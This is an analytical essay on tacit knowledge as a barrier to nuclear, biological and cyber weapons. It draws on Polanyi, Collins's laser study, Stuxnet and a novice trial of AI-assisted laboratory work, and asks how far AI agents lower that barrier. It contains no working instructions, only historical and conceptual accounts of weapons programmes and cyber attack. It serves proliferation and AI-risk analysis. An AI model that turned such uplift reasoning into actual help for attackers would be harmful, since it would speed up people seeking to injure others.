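# Tacit knowledge as a barrier to cyber attack, and how far AI agents erode it

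## What is tacit knowledge, and why is it said to limit the spread of weapons?

Tacit knowledge is skill or judgement that its holder has not put into words, and perhaps cannot. People gain it by practice or from others who already have it. Explicit knowledge is what people can write down, store and copy, such as a manual, a design or a computer program. Scholars of science and technology have used the distinction to explain why weapons spread slowly even when much of the science behind them is public. They argue that outsiders can get the documents, but that the skill needed to build a weapon from them stays with people who have done it before.

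Most of that argument concerns nuclear and biological weapons. It is less clear whether it ever applied to cyber attacks, and the answer now affects how to judge artificial intelligence (AI) systems that can write code, run software and correct their own mistakes. If a lack of skill stops most would-be attackers, AI that supplies it removes an unplanned protection that would be hard to restore. If skill was never the main obstacle, AI help for beginners changes less than it appears to, and efforts to prevent misuse should focus elsewhere.

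### Knowing more than one can tell

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, begins with cycling and swimming. People who can ride a bicycle usually cannot say how they keep their balance, and they may ride well even if their theory of it is entirely wrong. Polanyi explains this in terms of attention. A skilled person attends to the whole performance while relying on its parts, and cannot rely on a part and attend to it at the same time, so a batsman who looks at his bat instead of the ball misses the stroke.

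Judgement also depends on tacit knowledge. Polanyi held that a textbook's list of symptoms is useless to a medical student who has not learned to apply it at the bedside. Similarly, most people can recognise a friend at a glance but could not describe him well enough to distinguish him from many other people.

People can teach a skill without being able to describe all of it. Polanyi argued that instructions work only because the pupil tries intelligently to follow them and, in doing so, discovers something the teacher could not tell him. Researchers can break a skill into separate movements, which may help in training, but the learner must still find the knack of combining them. Some of what was tacit last year may be in a handbook this year, but learners have to work out for themselves whatever the handbook omits.

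Polanyi had a political stake in the idea of tacit knowledge. Michael Dennis recounts in *The Less Apparent Component*, a 2013 article on nuclear proliferation, that Polanyi opposed state planning of science, and the idea that some knowledge is too personal for any state to possess supported his case. His politics don't make him wrong, but they are a reason to look at what happens in actual laboratories.

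### Copying a laser

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new gas laser, the transversely excited atmospheric pressure carbon dioxide laser, or TEA laser, and other laboratories wanted one. The equipment was small and cost perhaps £500 to £2,000, and someone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days. It was easy to tell whether a copy worked, because a working laser's beam could make the laboratory wall smoke.

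In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins traced how the technique reached Britain. By the summer of 1971 he had found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed their members and later visited the five North American laboratories that had passed the technique on. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even counting unpublished reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. Often they built a copy that failed, then went back for another look. Collins also heard of two attempts to learn from someone who had all the particulars but had never built the laser himself, and both failed.

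In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins gives an example of what the documents left out. The laser's circuit diagram correctly showed the connections but not their lengths. A builder with only the diagram would naturally put the big, heavy capacitor on the bench. The lead from there to the top electrode was then too long, which gave it too much inductance (a resistance to rapid changes of current), and the laser did not fire. A builder who had visited a working laboratory copied the awkward metal frame that held the capacitor up close to the electrode.

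Written instructions could also mislead by being too exact. One laboratory passed on a set of equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that believed this found the job impossible. Another built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American one did so with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimated that a conversation between the British laboratories could have saved about six months and £2,000.

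The study proves somewhat less than its reputation suggests, because some of the failures came from information that people had and withheld. The laboratories were competing, and one scientist admitted to Collins that he told visitors the truth but never the whole truth. Collins thought the early articles were mostly claims to have built the laser first. A member of the inventing laboratory said that an article always contains enough to show you have done it but never enough to let anyone else do it. In the 2021 interview, Collins recalls that the journals had very good information on how to build the laser. That is hard to reconcile with his 1974 account, which is probably more reliable because he wrote it at the time. The 1974 account also mentions a later, unusually detailed article with scale drawings and part numbers. When Collins published, an American group was trying to build a laser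 from that article, and had begun by telephoning the people who wrote it.

Collins acknowledged that he had chosen a favourable case, a new experimental field where little of the skill had yet become part of ordinary training. He also accepted that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without help. One British and one French laboratory had come within about six months of the Canadians on a more advanced design.

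### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Collins had not heard of Polanyi when he did this work. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of his later book, he recalled that a referee told him he was writing about tacit knowledge. He came to think that his earlier writings had conflated different things, which *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (Collins 2010) separates.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that someone could describe but hasn't, perhaps because they are keeping it secret or haven't realized that the learner needs to be told. Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the trained body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and a person picks it up by living among its members. Collins's main example is the rules of a language. Cycling in traffic also draws on collective knowledge, because a rider has to know what drivers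 will expect.

In practice the three kinds occur together, and they feel alike to learners, who have to find someone who knows. They differ in what it would take to do without that person. Collins thinks people can in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but not collective knowledge, at least "as far as we can foresee", though he adds that this is not a prophecy. He points out that a bakery can mechanise much of a master baker's work, but how far a loaf can vary and still be acceptable depends on the people who eat bread.

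Collins says that much of what the laser builders lacked was relational knowledge. The capacitor lead looks like a clear case, because one sentence is enough to explain it once somebody knows to mention it. Collins finds this kind the least interesting theoretically. *At the margins of tacit knowledge* (Lynch, 2013) gives it more attention, because secrets and similar cases show how unclear the line between tacit and explicit knowledge can be. For weapons, it may well be the most important of the three kinds, since it is the kind that a well-informed and patient adviser could simply explain.

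### From laboratory skill to weapons

Scholars of weapons mostly distinguish explicit from tacit knowledge by how each is passed on. In a chapter of *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996), MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi define explicit knowledge as information or instructions in words or symbols, which people can therefore store, copy and pass on by impersonal means. Tacit knowledge cannot be passed on entirely by such means. Stolen documents therefore give a weapons programme only part of what it needs. Skills can also die out, and MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that even nuclear weapons could in a sense be uninvented if their designers left no successors.

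In their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi wrote that someone off the street who tries a delicate experiment from written instructions will get it wrong at first, and will acquire the skill "if at all, only slowly and painfully". The knowledge missing from the instructions could therefore be a lasting barrier or only a delay, depending on whether one stresses "if at all" or "slowly".

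The strong form of the claim is that a programme without the relevant tacit knowledge fails. Scholars rarely go that far, but Sonia Ouagrham-Gormley comes close in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. She argues that weapon-makers cannot use explicit data effectively without the tacit knowledge that goes with it, and that when some of that knowledge is missing, even experts find it very difficult or impossible to repeat earlier work. But she too allows that a group could build up the missing knowledge over time, at a speed that depends on what it starts with.

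The weak form of the claim is that a programme without tacit knowledge fails more often, costs more and takes longer. Dennis defends this form, calling a lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper, and the delay is useful because it gives governments time to notice and act. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, likewise writes that tacit knowledge can speed up a programme. MacKenzie and Spinardi are closer to this position than their talk of uninvention suggests, since they concede that a determined group might find a simpler route to a crude weapon.

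The weak form fits almost any history unless its defender says how long a delay it predicts. The strong form becomes circular if every success counts as proof that the people involved had the skill, because then nothing could refute it. A fair test must measure skill before anyone knows who succeeded.

An invented example illustrates the difference between the weak and strong forms. Suppose a job has five independent stages. In the weak form, an unskilled person might have a 50 per cent chance at each stage. He would get through all five about 3 times in 100, so he would need 32 tries on average, each taking time and money. A tool that raised his chance to 80 per cent at every stage would get him through about one time in three. In the strong form, his chance at one stage is zero, so he never succeeds until the tool covers that stage too, however much it helps with the other four.

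| If a tool begins to supply the skill | Strong form predicts | Weak form predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Novices without the tool | Practically none succeed | A few succeed, after many failures |
| The tool supplies part of the skill | No change while any essential piece is missing | Fewer failures, lower cost and less delay, by degrees |
| The tool supplies all of it | A sudden opening to people who had no chance before | More attempts and faster ones, many by people who might have managed anyway |
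| What defenders lose | A barrier | Warning time |

Tools have replaced laboratory skills before. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. At first, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could get the reaction to work. Now laboratories buy a machine, and staff need only learn to use it. This is called *black-boxing*, which means building a skill into a device or program so that its users no longer need the skill.

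Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that AI lowers the tacit knowledge barrier for biological weapons. She argues that step-by-step advice from an AI is still explicit knowledge, and that a beginner cannot tell when it is wrong. This is a serious objection when a person reads the advice and does the work by hand. It has less force when the machine also does the work, because no person then has to close Polanyi's gap between instructions and skill. Collins would deny that such a machine has knowledge, since it does not share human social life, but he accepts that machines can perform tasks, and an attack can harm its victim whether or not the machine has knowledge.

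### The vocabulary of AI and cyber attack

Suppose someone wants to steal the customer records of a small online shop. A *vulnerability* is a flaw in a system that an attacker could use, such as a login page that accepts a blank password. An *exploit* is the code or procedure that uses the flaw. The *attack chain* is the sequence of stages from first contact with the target to the attacker's goal. Here, the stages are finding the shop's server, getting in, reaching the database and copying the records out. An *active defender* is a security team that watches the network and responds during an attack. If the shop employs one, the team may notice the odd login and stop the attack partway through.

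The thief may be a *novice*, with no relevant training, or a *technical user* with general computing skill, such as a web designer. An *expert* is a practised attacker or a security researcher. In *chatbot use*, a person asks an AI for advice or code but carries out the work themselves, for example by pasting in an error message, reading the explanation and typing the correction. An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal by running tools, reading the results and choosing its next action, with little or no human help. For example, an agent told to check a server for flaws runs a scanner and uses the report to decide what to look at next.

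*Uplift* is how much more a person achieves with AI than a similar person does without it. If 10 in 100 novices finish a task without AI and 30 in 100 similar novices finish it with AI, the uplift is 20 percentage points.

Researchers use practice targets to measure such things without harming anyone. A *capture-the-flag challenge*, or CTF, is a security puzzle in which the player must find a hidden string of characters in a deliberately vulnerable system, such as a code word on the private page of a mock website. A *cyber range* is a simulated network, such as that of a made-up company with twenty computers, in which a person or model must carry out a whole attack chain.

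An *open-weight model* is an AI model whose parameters, the numbers set by training, anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. If a thief runs one on his own computer, the developer cannot stop him by closing an account. A *threat model* is a statement of who might cause what harm, by what route, and what hinders them. One example is that a novice with an agent steals records from small shops through known flaws the shops have not repaired, and that until now only his lack of skill has prevented this.

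## How strong is the evidence from nuclear and biological weapons?

Carrigan and Dennis both draw on MacKenzie and Spinardi's 1995 article, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. Much of the physics of the atomic bomb is public, and MacKenzie and Spinardi examine whether someone with that physics and a good set of drawings could build a bomb. Their evidence comes from the first bomb project, professional bomb designers, and later bomb programs in other countries.

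### Los Alamos and the designers

When the Los Alamos laboratory opened in 1943 to build the first atomic bomb, many physicists thought that producing the plutonium and enriched uranium would be harder than designing the bomb. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join because he thought the design work would be too easy. The first plans provided for 18 scientists, 20 assistants and 5 secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000, and much of their work was engineering that the physicists hadn't foreseen.

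MacKenzie and Spinardi infer that knowing the physics is not enough to build a bomb. That is surely right, but it is weak evidence that the missing knowledge was tacit. Some of what the laboratory needed to know was still unknown to anyone in 1943, and some may have been in metallurgy and engineering textbooks. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that explicit knowledge from other fields might account for everything the physics left out, though they doubt it.

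Their interviews with nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories are better evidence. By the late 1980s the American laboratories had simulation programs of up to a million lines, running on the fastest computers in the world, but designers said they still needed intuition. One said the programs explained 95 per cent of the physics at best, and sometimes only half. Designers thought a prediction "pretty good" if the explosion came within 25 per cent of it. They filled the gap with judgement, meaning a feel for which results to trust and which small changes to worry about. One designer had tried to put all of this into a classified textbook and failed, because the subject was "too dynamic".

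A newcomer who knew the right physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. Dennis also says it takes roughly ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer. The interviewees counted fifty to seventy good designers in the United States in the late 1980s. Production also depended on judgement. When a part had a nick or scratch, a designer had to decide whether it mattered. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, dealt with 150 to 200 such questions a month for each weapon system.

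The interviewees had a motive for stressing judgement. Many of them opposed a ban on nuclear tests, and the claim that only testing can train a designer supports their position. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and neither did the computing specialists, who had the most to gain from saying that programs were enough. A more serious problem is that nearly all the interviewees had worked on sophisticated weapons, which leave little margin for error compared with bulky, old-fashioned bombs. The interviews are therefore a much better guide to designing sophisticated weapons than to building a first bomb.

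### What happened when others tried to copy the bomb

In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a diagram and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. The Soviet team decided to copy it, but this took them four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, asked for 70 people and had to explain why he wanted so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. By his account, the documents saved little experimental work because his staff had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments.

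Besides documents, Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos as members of a British mission. They helped write a manual from memory, but the British bomb still took five years. No one in the group had worked on every part of the American bomb, and they knew what a finished component should be like but not how to make it. They also changed the design twice, the first time because they thought it unsafe for an aircraft to take off with a fully assembled bomb.

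The table gives the dates that MacKenzie and Spinardi collected for programmes whose start and first success they could at least roughly establish.

| Country | Help with bomb design from an earlier programme | Start | First test or weapon | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | None | 1942 | 1945 | 3 |
| Soviet Union | Stolen description of the American bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 4 |
| Britain | Staff who had worked at Los Alamos | 1947 | 1952 | 5 |
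| France | None known | 1955 | 1960 | 5 |
| China | Scraps of Soviet data | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 |
| India | Uncertain | about 1964 | 1974 | about 10 |
| South Africa | Uncertain | 1971 | 1979 | 8 |

These figures support the argument less than they seem to. They include the time it took to produce the plutonium or enriched uranium, usually a far bigger job than the design, and MacKenzie and Spinardi warn that nobody can tell how long the design alone would have taken. The first tests outside the United States also all seem to have worked, which counts against the view that the skill stays with the people who invented it. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs made that step faster than the Americans had.

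Livermore is a better test, because it could draw on the American stock of bomb material from the day it opened in September 1952. Its staff also had access to all the explicit knowledge from Los Alamos, yet their first two test devices, in the spring of 1953, fizzled, and one did not knock down the tower it stood on. Dennis takes this as evidence that making a weapon was hard for competent professionals even when they had all the explicit knowledge. But he acknowledges that Livermore had chosen not to copy Los Alamos and was trying out new materials, and a new design can fail even when experienced people build it. The laboratory had its first successful test in March 1955, two and a half years after it opened.

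Pakistan's builders were trying to copy an existing design. According to press reports, which Dennis treats with some caution, China gave Pakistan blueprints for a bomb in 1982, along with enough enriched uranium for two. Dennis thinks this made little difference to the speed of the programme, because the Pakistanis still had to learn how to build the bomb. An American official quoted by MacKenzie and Spinardi compared such blueprints to a recipe, which doesn't guarantee that a beginner's first cake will succeed. If the reports are accurate, this is probably the best single case for the tacit knowledge argument. Even in this case, though, missing skill delayed Pakistan by several years but did not stop it.

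### Could the world forget how to make nuclear weapons?

MacKenzie and Spinardi's best-known conclusion from this evidence is that nuclear weapons could, in a qualified sense, be uninvented. If every country stopped designing and making them for about two generations, the judgement needed to build them would be lost even though the documents survived, and anyone who wanted a bomb would have to reinvent it. With luck, intelligence agencies would notice the effort before it succeeded.

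The evidence from nuclear weapons needs large qualifications. Later builders would know from the start that a bomb is possible, so they would waste less effort. They could learn many of the skills in the nuclear power industry. They might also take shortcuts to a crude device, as South Africa did to some extent, according to the newspaper article by Mackenzie and Spinardi.

They also thought that countries might lose the skill by accident while keeping their weapons. During a voluntary pause in testing that began in 1958, American laboratory staff increasingly trusted their computer programs. A test after the pause showed that they had badly underestimated how ageing affected the weapons. By 1995 the United States, Britain and Russia had all stopped testing again, and the designers who had learned from tests were retiring.

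Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, makes a similar argument but gives lost skill a smaller role. He treats a nuclear weapons complex as a large system of materials, competences, institutions and meanings, and says that disarmament becomes harder to reverse as the whole system breaks down. That seems more realistic. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves thought that uninvention would also require governments that no longer wanted the bomb and control over bomb materials.

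### Biological weapons

Bomb material is very hard to produce, so its scarcity could explain much of the slow spread of nuclear weapons. Biological materials and equipment have many peaceful uses and are much easier to obtain. If biological weapons have spread slowly too, something else must be holding them back. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argued in *Barriers to bioweapons* that this was knowledge, which analysts had wrongly assumed to be easy to transfer. She also doubts that AI advice lowers the barrier. Her 2014 book, also called *Barriers to Bioweapons*, compares the programmes of the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo underground in 1995.

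In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, one of her main examples is Vector, a Soviet facility founded in the 1970s. It recruited leading virologists from Novosibirsk who had never worked on weapons. They needed about five years to learn, even with instructors from another Soviet weapons facility. Veterans of the American programme, which had nobody to learn from, told her it had taken them about two decades. She adds that experience with one organism is of little use with another, so a group that fails and switches organisms has to start again. By her count, only the United States and the Soviet Union ever succeeded, and only to a limited extent.

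She also describes a Russian veteran who at first said that terrorists could of course make such a weapon. When she asked him to go through the whole process, he kept thinking of more things they would need to know, and eventually admitted that it was not so simple. American veterans reacted the same way. Experts do tend to forget what they once had to learn, but almost any job sounds harder when someone lists its steps.

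In a roundtable on Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016, *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*), Philip Egert highlights its evidence that programmes lost skill when they moved. Both superpowers suffered delays and repeated failures when they transferred work between sites, and Aum Shinrikyo had the same trouble on a small scale when it moved its operations from Tokyo to Mount Fuji to avoid discovery. In Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account, organisation matters as much as individual talent. Soviet central planning encouraged staff to follow the approved procedure, and sometimes to fake results. The Iraqi and South African programmes chose people for their loyalty, and fear distorted their decisions. Aum, which had no state behind it, had similar problems.

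Vogel's *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development* applied similar ideas to the fear that Soviet weapons scientists would take their skills to hostile states or terrorists after 1991. According to Egert, Vogel argues in a later book that analysts concentrate on technical factors and neglect the social conditions around them. If so, a scientist who emigrates takes only part of a programme's knowledge. According to Carrigan, the feared exodus of nuclear scientists to hostile states never happened.

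### How much of the delay was due to missing skill?

Jacques Hymans, a political scientist who agrees with much of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, says in the same roundtable that she never defines success. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet facility at Sverdlovsk, and Hymans says it might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing towards the town. Yet according to the book, the Soviet Union did not begin large-scale tests of an anthrax weapon until the late 1980s. A programme can therefore be capable of killing a great many people even if it fails to give its army a usable weapon. He also disputes that South Africa's programme failed, because its main task was to produce assassination weapons and it did so.

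Hymans asks how the Soviet programme achieved anything when it was so badly run. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley credits the country's long tradition of research in the relevant sciences. But Iraq also began with reasonably good scientists, and she says that the two programmes had similar management. Hymans suggests that the Soviet programme was so large and fragmented that its scientists could escape Moscow's attention, while Iraq's scientists could not escape their government's. He may be wrong, and five programmes are too few to settle the question. With so many possible causes, it is much easier to explain a failure afterwards than to predict one.

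The evidence from Iraq's nuclear programme has the same problem. The programme began in the mid-1970s, bought much of the equipment it needed and searched the literature thoroughly, but had not produced a bomb by 1991. MacKenzie and Spinardi emphasise its shortage of skilled people. However, Israel had bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, which left the programme with the harder job of enriching uranium, and foreign authorities had intercepted some of its purchases. Lynn Eden's introduction to the roundtable also mentions Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's research on Iraq and Libya, where frightened scientists and officials gave their rulers unrealistic estimates of progress.

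Ben Ouagrham-Gormley treats management and politics as part of the tacit knowledge explanation rather than as rival explanations, because they help or hinder people in acquiring skill and passing it on. This has some merit, since colleagues cannot learn from a failed experiment that a scientist hides. But if bad management counts as a cause of missing skill, almost every failed programme will seem to confirm the theory.

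The nuclear record counts against the strong claim that programmes without the tacit skill fail, because most states that persisted got the bomb. Carrigan found that these states almost never recruited foreigners for any important part of the work. They trained their own people, often by sending them to civil nuclear laboratories abroad. She also describes how many of Iran's centrifuges for enriching uranium were destroying themselves. The engineers eventually found that technicians had assembled the parts with bare hands, and that traces of sweat were enough to unbalance the machines. They lost a number of centrifuges and probably some weeks. In Collins's terms the missing knowledge was relational, because someone who knew about the problem could have explained it in one sentence.

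States could withstand such delays, but a small group with little money might never get through them. Aum Shinrikyo's failure with biological weapons fits that view, though it is only one case. The rarity of other cases is hard to interpret, because it could reflect how few groups have tried rather than how hard the weapons are to make. Egert points out that a terrorist group can do enormous harm with ordinary explosives, so it has little reason to spend years on a weapon that may not work.

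### How machines take over a skill

A skill barrier can also fall without more people acquiring the skill. This happened with the polymerase chain reaction, when a standard machine began to do work that had required technicians with "golden hands".

The particle accelerator, another of Dennis's examples, has a similar history. In the 1930s physicists could read many papers on the cyclotron, an early accelerator invented by Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley, but laboratories often could not build one without help from one of his students. Merle Tuve, among the best experimental physicists of the time, brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure of success. Today a company can buy an accelerator for industrial use. Calculation changed even more. At Los Alamos a group of women, many of them scientists' wives, worked for weeks on hand-operated calculators to do the arithmetic for the plutonium bomb.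 By the mid-1990s, as MacKenzie and Spinardi noted, it was neither difficult nor expensive to buy a computer as fast as those the weapons laboratories had used in the early 1970s.

Some people expect the same of biology. An article quoted in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* calls synthetic biology, which aims to make organisms easier to engineer, a "sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge". *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* identifies five "myths" in this way of thinking. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is also sceptical, because a machine does not come with the experience needed to use it well. Iraq's purchases support her view, and so does Libya's experience. Dennis recounts that the Pakistani supplier A. Q. Khan apparently promised Libya a complete system for producing nuclear weapons, although it was unclear who in the country could have run it.

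The disagreement is partly about how much of the job a machine does. The polymerase chain reaction is a single step that many laboratories repeat in much the same way, so manufacturers had good reason to perfect a machine for it. A weapons programme has to fit many steps together and work out why they fail, and no manufacturer sold a machine that could do this.

### A trial of novices with and without AI

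An experiment can isolate the role of skill by holding money, materials and management constant, which is difficult with historical cases. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment, run in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instruction in the laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. Assessors judged the results without knowing who had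 used AI.

The trial's main measure was whether people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference was not significant, but with so few successes the trial could easily have missed a real one. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate with AI runs from about a quarter of the rate without it to more than two and a half times that rate. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the interval around that estimate also included no benefit.

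Nine people finished the core tasks without a teacher, which fits the weak form of the claim better than the strong one. However, half of all participants were studying biological sciences. The AI models, now more than a year old, could only give advice, and the participants did all the laboratory work by hand.

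## Does attacking computer systems depend on tacit knowledge in the same way?

Several scholars of cyber conflict argue that attackers depend on skill and organisation much as weapon-makers do, even though attacking a computer system involves almost none of the handwork that the biology trial required. Most of their evidence comes from states attacking carefully chosen targets, so it may not apply well to thieves who will steal from anyone.

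### What Stuxnet cost its makers

The case they discuss most is Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010. The United States and Israel reportedly built it to sabotage the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. It interfered with the centrifuges' valves and speed irregularly enough that the failures looked like ordinary breakdowns. Max Smeets, a political scientist who studies military cyber forces, says in Hear This Idea's *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons* that many Iranian scientists attributed the breakdowns to mistakes, and that some lost their jobs. That explanation was probably easy to believe because the programme had already ruined centrifuges by assembling them with bare hands.

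Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, used Stuxnet to question the common view that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace. She argues that the advantage depends on how well each side manages complex technology and how complicated its goal is. Breaking into a network is a fairly simple goal, and attackers usually achieve it because the defenders managed their systems badly. Sabotaging a machine is much harder. The attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars on Stuxnet, by the estimate in Slayton's *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017), while Iran spent only tens of millions on defence. Stuxnet set Iran's nuclear programme back by less than three months.

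Most of the money went on skilled people, including nuclear engineers. Slayton explains in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, a Belfer Center policy brief, that much of the detailed knowledge needed to run an industrial control system is tacit. Engineers pass it on to one another and never write it down, so an attacker cannot steal it from a computer and has to send spies. According to Smeets, a Dutch agent posing as a mechanic gathered information at Natanz. In Collins's terms this knowledge is relational, like the length of the laser's capacitor lead, because any of the plant's engineers could have explained it but the attackers could not ask them.

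Slayton calls her figures retrospective, order-of-magnitude estimates. They also measure cost, and high spending on skilled labour doesn't prove that the skill was tacit. The cost didn't deter anyone either, since she estimates that both sides valued Iran's nuclear programme at about $10 billion a year. Brandon Valeriano, who reviewed the article, objected that Stuxnet is probably an outlier. Slayton replied that it deserves study because many states want to cause physical damage through computers, and Russia had since blacked out parts of Ukraine's electricity grid. That is a good reason to study Stuxnet, but a secret, heavily guarded enrichment plant is still much harder to attack than most targets.

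Jon Lindsay had earlier reached a similar view of Stuxnet. In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), he argued that cyber attack slightly strengthens actors who are already strong, because turning access to a computer into a weapon is so complicated. He gave more detail in *A Cyber Disagreement*, his 2014 exchange of letters with Kello. The American government had reportedly authorised $300 million for covert projects against Iran's nuclear programme, on top of the expertise its intelligence agencies already had. Iran's defences were poor, with default passwords and known flaws left in place, but the attackers still spent years on reconnaissance. They also avoided causing a catastrophic breakdown, apparently for fear that the Iranians would notice, so the need to stay hidden limited the damage they could do.

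Lucas Kello, his opponent in that exchange, thinks cyber weapons are far more dangerous than Lindsay does. But Kello concedes in a brief for the Belfer Center that the high cost of a high-impact operation limits what weak states and non-state groups can gain. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reports that scholars generally lean towards the view that attackers have the advantage, though there is no consensus. Some of this disagreement arises because they have different kinds of attack in mind. The security expert Bruce Schneier regularly says that attack is easier than defence on the internet, but he accepts in *Attack vs. Defense in Nation-State Cyber Operations* that the two are more balanced when governments attack each other.

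### What a cyber force needs besides code

More than 40 states have publicly set up a military cyber command, but relatively few have used one to attack. In *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought*, Smeets (2022) sorts what such a force needs into people, exploits, toolset, infrastructure and organisational structure (PETIO). He puts people first. A force needs staff to find flaws and to write and test code, as well as linguists, lawyers, analysts who know how people in the target organisation will react, and strategists who can say what the attack is supposed to achieve.

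Smeets thinks that exploits for unknown flaws get too much attention. He quotes Rob Joyce, then head of the hacking unit at America's National Security Agency (NSA), who said that persistence and focus will get an attacker into any large network without such exploits. It matters more to know the network, ideally better than its owners do. Dan Geer, whom Smeets also quotes, thinks foreseeing what a tool will meet inside a target is harder than finding a flaw. Serious attackers therefore rehearse. Before using Stuxnet, the United States and Israel built a replica of part of the Natanz plant and tested the program on centrifuges from Muammar Gaddafi's Libya.

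Smeets's remarks about training come closest to what the bomb designers said about judgement. Some governments believe they can train an operator in six weeks, while others have concluded that it takes at least a year. A curriculum is hard to write because many of the best hackers learned by playing with computers as children and at hacker camps. Skills also fade, and some units in the NATO alliance have never carried out a real attack. The Russian military unit known as Sandworm, by contrast, has improved over years of operations against Ukraine's power grid, though it still sometimes fails, as it did when it tried to cut off power after the full-scale invasion of 2022.

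All this supports the weak form of the tacit knowledge claim, but less strongly than the list of requirements suggests, because some of the requirements, such as having lawyers approve targets, apply to lawful governments and not to criminals. The Dutch and German commands need a parliamentary mandate before they can attack and are not allowed to operate in peacetime, so their inactivity could be due to law as much as to lack of skill.

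Egloff and Shires (2021), in *Offensive Cyber Capabilities and State Violence*, define an offensive cyber capability as the combination of people, technologies and organisational attributes that makes an operation possible. States put this combination together for each mission rather than keeping it in stock like weapons. Armies do seem to treat people as the scarce part. *Cultural Change in Military Organizations* (2025), a study of how the US Army created a separate branch for its cyber personnel, cites Slayton's point about relative skill to explain why such decisions matter. But the definition cannot settle whether a group without an organisation would fail, because it would count that group as lacking capability even if its attack succeeded.

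Smeets limits his argument to targeted attacks, which he explains by comparing two ways of stealing a handbag from a car. A thief who will take any bag needs a hammer and a quiet street, but one who must take a particular bag from a moving car at two o'clock needs to know the route, get close, and be certain of breaking the window on the first try. Smeets thinks that someone who doesn't much care about the target, the timing or the exact effect can manage an attack after a single hacking course. If he is right, skill was never much of a barrier to crude attacks, even before AI.

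### Why software is a different case

A working program has to include every step because a computer carries it out, whereas Collins's laser builders had to fill the gaps in a diagram. Anyone can also easily make an exact copy of a program, and the copy works as well as the original under the same conditions. Each program is therefore a small case of black-boxing, though its user still needs to know when to run it and what to do if it fails.

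Attacking computer systems also requires little of what Collins calls somatic knowledge, such as how to balance on a bicycle or keep a delicate reaction clean. The exceptions involve getting a person into a building, as when someone posed as a mechanic at Natanz.

Attempts also take little effort, and feedback is quick. The laser builders too could tell at once whether a copy worked, but not why it had failed, and they had to rebuild equipment for each new attempt. A programmer usually gets an error message within seconds and can try again a hundred times in an afternoon. This advantage is greatest on the attacker's own computer. Inside a target's network, a failed attempt may alert the defenders, who may then close the way in. Slayton adds that successful intruders rarely reveal their failed attempts, so outsiders see the easy attempt that worked and overlook the rest of the effort.

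Long before AI agents, attackers could also buy or copy other people's skill. In *How Much Does a Cyber Weapon Cost?*, Smeets describes attackers who turned parts of their work into standard toolkits, built on each other's malicious code and made fewer mistakes over time. Even careless work can do a lot of damage. The Shamoon program, which wiped 30,000 workstations at the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012, had at least four significant coding errors. AEP's *Commodification of Cyber Capabilities* (2019), from an American programme of government and company analysts, describes non-state actors building capabilities that only a handful of states once had.

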